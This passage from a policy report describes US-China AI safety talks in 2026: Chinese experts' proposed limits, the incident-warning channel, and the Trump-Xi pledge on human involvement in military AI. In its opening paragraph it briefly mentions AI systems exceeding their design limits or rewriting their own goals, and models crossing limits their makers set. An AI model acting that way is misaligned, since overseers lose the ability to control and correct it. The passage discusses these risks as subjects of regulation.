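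They did support some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what people who fear loss of control want. Gong wanted mandatory reporting of incidents, and pointed out that civil aviation keeps strict safety rules and still innovates. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. Beijing might therefore be more likely to accept a shared rule against particular kinds of system than a general request to slow down. None of these speakers claimed that China had sped up, or would speed up, because Americans were pausing.

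### The talks between the two governments

The United States and China now discuss AI risks, but the companies' restraint can't have started the talks. The two presidents agreed to them when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That was before the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses and Amodei's essay. Official talks on AI safety had been frozen for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

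Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first exchange on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the technology. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese text refers to AI. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

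The agenda for the US-China dialogue was modest. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared definition of major risks and rules on which incidents to report and how quickly. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither list included the pace of development. The analyst Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before even the incident channel can work, each government must make its own companies report accidents.

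The best-documented agreement from Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The "joint guardrails" Trump announced after the meeting thus include no known limit on building more powerful AI systems.

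It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. In early December, Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the summit. The two may have talked elsewhere or sent junior officials, but neither government seems to have announced a result.

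Comments by two American analysts suggest that a one-sided pause might make these talks harder. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve them, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He might be less willing to talk if he saw that lead disappearing during a pause. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks cooperation is difficult partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A pause would strengthen that belief, at least until Chinese developers ran out of American models to copy. These are judgements about two governments at one moment, and a serious accident could change both, but they give some reason to doubt that China would be easier to bargain with if the United States stopped.
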